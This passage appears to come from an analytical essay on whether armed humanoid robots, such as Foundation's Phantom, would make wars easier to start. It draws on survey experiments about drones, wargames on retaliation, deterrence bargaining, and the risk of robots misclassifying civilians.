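Armed drones are the nearest precedent, because they also let an army kill without endangering the person who fires. In early 2015 the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether this makes Americans more willing to use force. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), they recruited more than 3,000 people online and gave each of them one of twelve mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile state, stopping mass killings or protecting a government from overthrow).

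Readers favoured drones over ground troops for all four purposes, but the effect was modest, about as large as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards supporting a war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) reports a similar experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and an online sample of 1,202. In the representative sample, the odds of the strongest support were 28 percent lower for ground troops than for drones, after adjusting for age, party and other traits. In the online sample, they were 35 to 37 percent lower. Drones and piloted aircraft got about the same support. Participants expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but not more civilian deaths or a lower chance of success. The soldiers' safety therefore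 seems to explain the difference, as van Rooijen's argument requires.

In *Prone to Drone*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Shelby also found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces, so they were more willing to support using force.

Another experiment in the 2018 book counts against her argument. Walsh and Schulzke tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. They described a risky military venture and offered a non-violent alternative. Readers consistently wanted to try the alternative first, even when the military option used a drone.

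The surveys carry over to armed humanoids fairly well, because humanoids would replace infantry, and the surveys showed an effect only in the comparison with ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke expect ground robots to give soldiers the same protection as drones do. They think people might feel some loss when an enemy destroys a humanoid, but much less than when a soldier dies.

Ground robots could have a larger effect than drones. A drone can kill someone in a town but cannot search the town or hold it. Governments have needed soldiers for that, and the risk of losing them has been a reason not to try. Robots that could search and hold a town would remove that reason.

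The other reason is that the experiments measured support for starting an attack, not for continuing a war. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all had considerable support early on and lost it later. If most of the losses were robots instead of soldiers, a government might find it easier to keep fighting into a fifth or sixth year, even if robots had hardly affected its decision to start.

But voters don't order attacks, and someone reading a mock news story has little at stake, so evidence of how officials and officers behave is also useful.

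### Shooting down a machine

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands an Air Force reserve squadron, ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to an enemy shooting down an American military aircraft (Lin-Greenberg 2020, *Wargame of Drones*). He told some teams, chosen at random, that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. No team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave.

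Schleusener notes that when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, the absence of casualties made it easier for the United States to de-escalate.

Lin-Greenberg nevertheless thinks drones make confrontations more common, though most have stayed small so far. Countries are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force", he says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. His view supports van Rooijen's on how often governments use force, but it weakens the further fear that every new use of force will grow into a war.

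The finding about restraint does not apply well to armed humanoids. In the wargames, the team deciding whether to retaliate had lost a machine. If a humanoid enters a house in another country and kills three citizens, the country that sent it may accept the loss of the robot, but the victims' government would be under much the same pressure to retaliate as if soldiers had killed them.

### Would a robot army deter anyone?

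Walsh and Schulzke's book uses a standard idea from the study of war that helps in judging Pathak's claim about deterrence. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so there is normally a range of deals that both would prefer to fighting. The greater the losses a war would bring, the wider the range. Nuclear weapons widen it by making those losses far greater, while drones narrow it by reducing the losses of whoever has them.

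In another example with invented numbers, countries A and B are arguing over territory worth 100 points. A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 20 points by fighting. A can therefore expect 40 points from a war (60 minus 20), and B can expect 20 (40 minus 20). Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 points is better for both than fighting.

Suppose A buys robots that reduce its losses from fighting to 5 points. A can then expect 55 points from a war and will refuse any deal worth less. The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 40 points to 25. B may well give in and offer more, which is roughly what Pathak means by peace through strength. But B has less room for error, and if it misjudges how much A wants, A has less reason to avoid war.

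If the robots also raise A's chance of winning, B can expect to gain less from a war and has less reason to start one. So Pathak is probably right that a strong robot army would discourage attacks on the country that owns it. But he leaves out that the army would also make its owner more willing to attack others. Americans who trust every future president with that choice may not mind, but other countries presumably would.

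Sending robots may also be a poor way to show determination. In one of Lin-Greenberg's exercises, players could send a B-2 bomber or a similar aircraft without a crew. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked to send both because they thought the uncrewed bomber showed capability. An enemy facing only robots might conclude that their owner is well equipped but doesn't care enough about the dispute to risk lives.

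### Have drones spared civilians?

Drones can watch a target for hours and strike with small missiles, so in principle they should kill fewer bystanders than other weapons, but it is hard to check whether they have. Walsh and Schulzke write that most independent estimates put civilian deaths from American drone strikes under Presidents Bush and Obama at fewer than a thousand, far fewer than in the ground wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They add that drones "may even" kill fewer civilians per attack than special forces or cruise missiles.

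Comparing the drone campaigns with whole wars reveals little about precision, because the campaigns involved much less fighting. Deaths per attack would be a better measure, but Walsh and Schulzke wrote in 2018 that the American government had been reluctant to say how many strikes it launched or how many people they killed. A precise weapon can also hit its target and still kill the wrong people because of bad intelligence, and so could an armed robot.

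The drone campaigns also show how hard it is to tell what a new weapon replaces. Obama took office promising to wind down the American troop presence in Iraq, and he expanded drone strikes in Pakistan. The drones may have saved lives if he would otherwise have sent commandos or bombers. If he would otherwise have done nothing, they added deaths, though some of those killed might have gone on to kill others.

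Precision can make force easier to use. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four survey experiments in the United States and Britain in which support for military action was always lower when more civilians died. A weapon with a reputation for sparing civilians should therefore make it easier to win public support for an attack. Foundation's promise to protect bystanders could lower the barrier to war in the same way as its promise to protect soldiers.

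Public reaction to civilian deaths may discourage some use of armed robots. Walsh and Schulzke found that people who had read that a weapon was accurate were more upset when it killed civilians than people who had read that it was inaccurate, although the death toll was the same. Participants also worried more about civilians when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot aboard. Voters might therefore be less forgiving of a government if robots it sent into a house killed a family than if frightened soldiers did.

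### A robot in a house full of people

The best argument that armed robots would be more precise is that a robot does not have to shoot to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether a man reaching under a sofa cushion pulls out a pistol or a phone. This argument applies more to robots on the ground than to drones.

According to ELCA's *The Drone Wars and Just War*, the philosopher Michael Walzer has suggested that one sign of how seriously a people takes the ethics of war is how much risk its soldiers will bear to protect civilians. Robots would let an army accept that risk without losing soldiers' lives. A commander could order robots never to fire until someone had fired at them, an order few commanders would give to young human soldiers.

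An order to let the gunman shoot first would save civilians only if armies gave it and stuck to it. Pathak wants the robot that goes through the door first to be "deadly", because he thinks gunmen will hide from a docile one. A robot that always lets the gunman shoot first is less of a threat. It would also be shot often. Each Phantom costs $100,000 or more, and a commander who had lost ten in a week would be tempted to relax the rule.

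If the robot may fire first, it has to tell fighters from civilians, and even a small error rate does a lot of damage when most people are civilians. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that robots search 100 homes with five people in each, and that 10 of the 500 people are fighters. The robots classify people correctly 98 percent of the time. They will identify nearly all of the fighters, but they will also label about 10 of the 490 civilians as fighters. Half of the people they pick out as targets would be innocent. (A person checking each case might catch some of the mistakes, which is one reason to want human sign-off.)

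The robot would also have to recognise when a fighter was no longer a lawful target. It would be hard to tell, for example, whether a wounded man was reaching for a bandage or a grenade.

People's views of autonomous weapons seem to depend on this kind of error. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than systems under human control. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

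This is encouraging for Foundation, since good test results might win over many people who now dislike the idea. But it also means that public unease is a weak barrier to war, because much of it might disappear if robots became accurate, or if a government merely persuaded voters that they were.

### The danger of a familiar shape

Van Rooijen finds humanoids "extra worrying" because people who are used to unarmed ones may not see the danger of an armed one. At a checkpoint, for example, they might come too close or ignore a warning.

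Foundation has a fairly good reply. Soldiers are shaped like everyone else, but people rarely mistake them for civilians because they notice the uniform and the rifle. A humanoid holding a rifle looks armed too. Foundation could also paint its armed robots a particular colour or fit them with lights and a loud recorded warning.

The reply works better at a checkpoint than at the front, where an army will not want its robots to light up. People also read a soldier's face and voice for signs of alarm, but Phantom has a blank black visor. Small children are the hardest case because they may not know what a rifle means. Pathak told Koetsier that even the unarmed Phantom is not safe enough to have around children, because it is heavy and can fall on someone.

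He also told Koetsier that the right robot for the home is probably not a humanoid, and that it has to "feel safe" to the people living with it. If the whole industry agreed, fewer people would grow up with humanoids at home. But other companies want to put them there, and *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that Foundation intends the same Phantom for both warehouses and the military. The company could give the armed version an obviously different body, but it would then lose some of the savings from building one robot for every customer.

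Van Rooijen's worry is a prediction for now. It applies mainly where civilian humanoids are common, and few people in a Ukrainian village have ever worked beside one.

People could also mistake unarmed robots for armed ones. Once some humanoids carry guns, a fighter hiding in a cellar has good reason to shoot any humanoid that comes down the steps, including an unarmed one sent to carry out the wounded.
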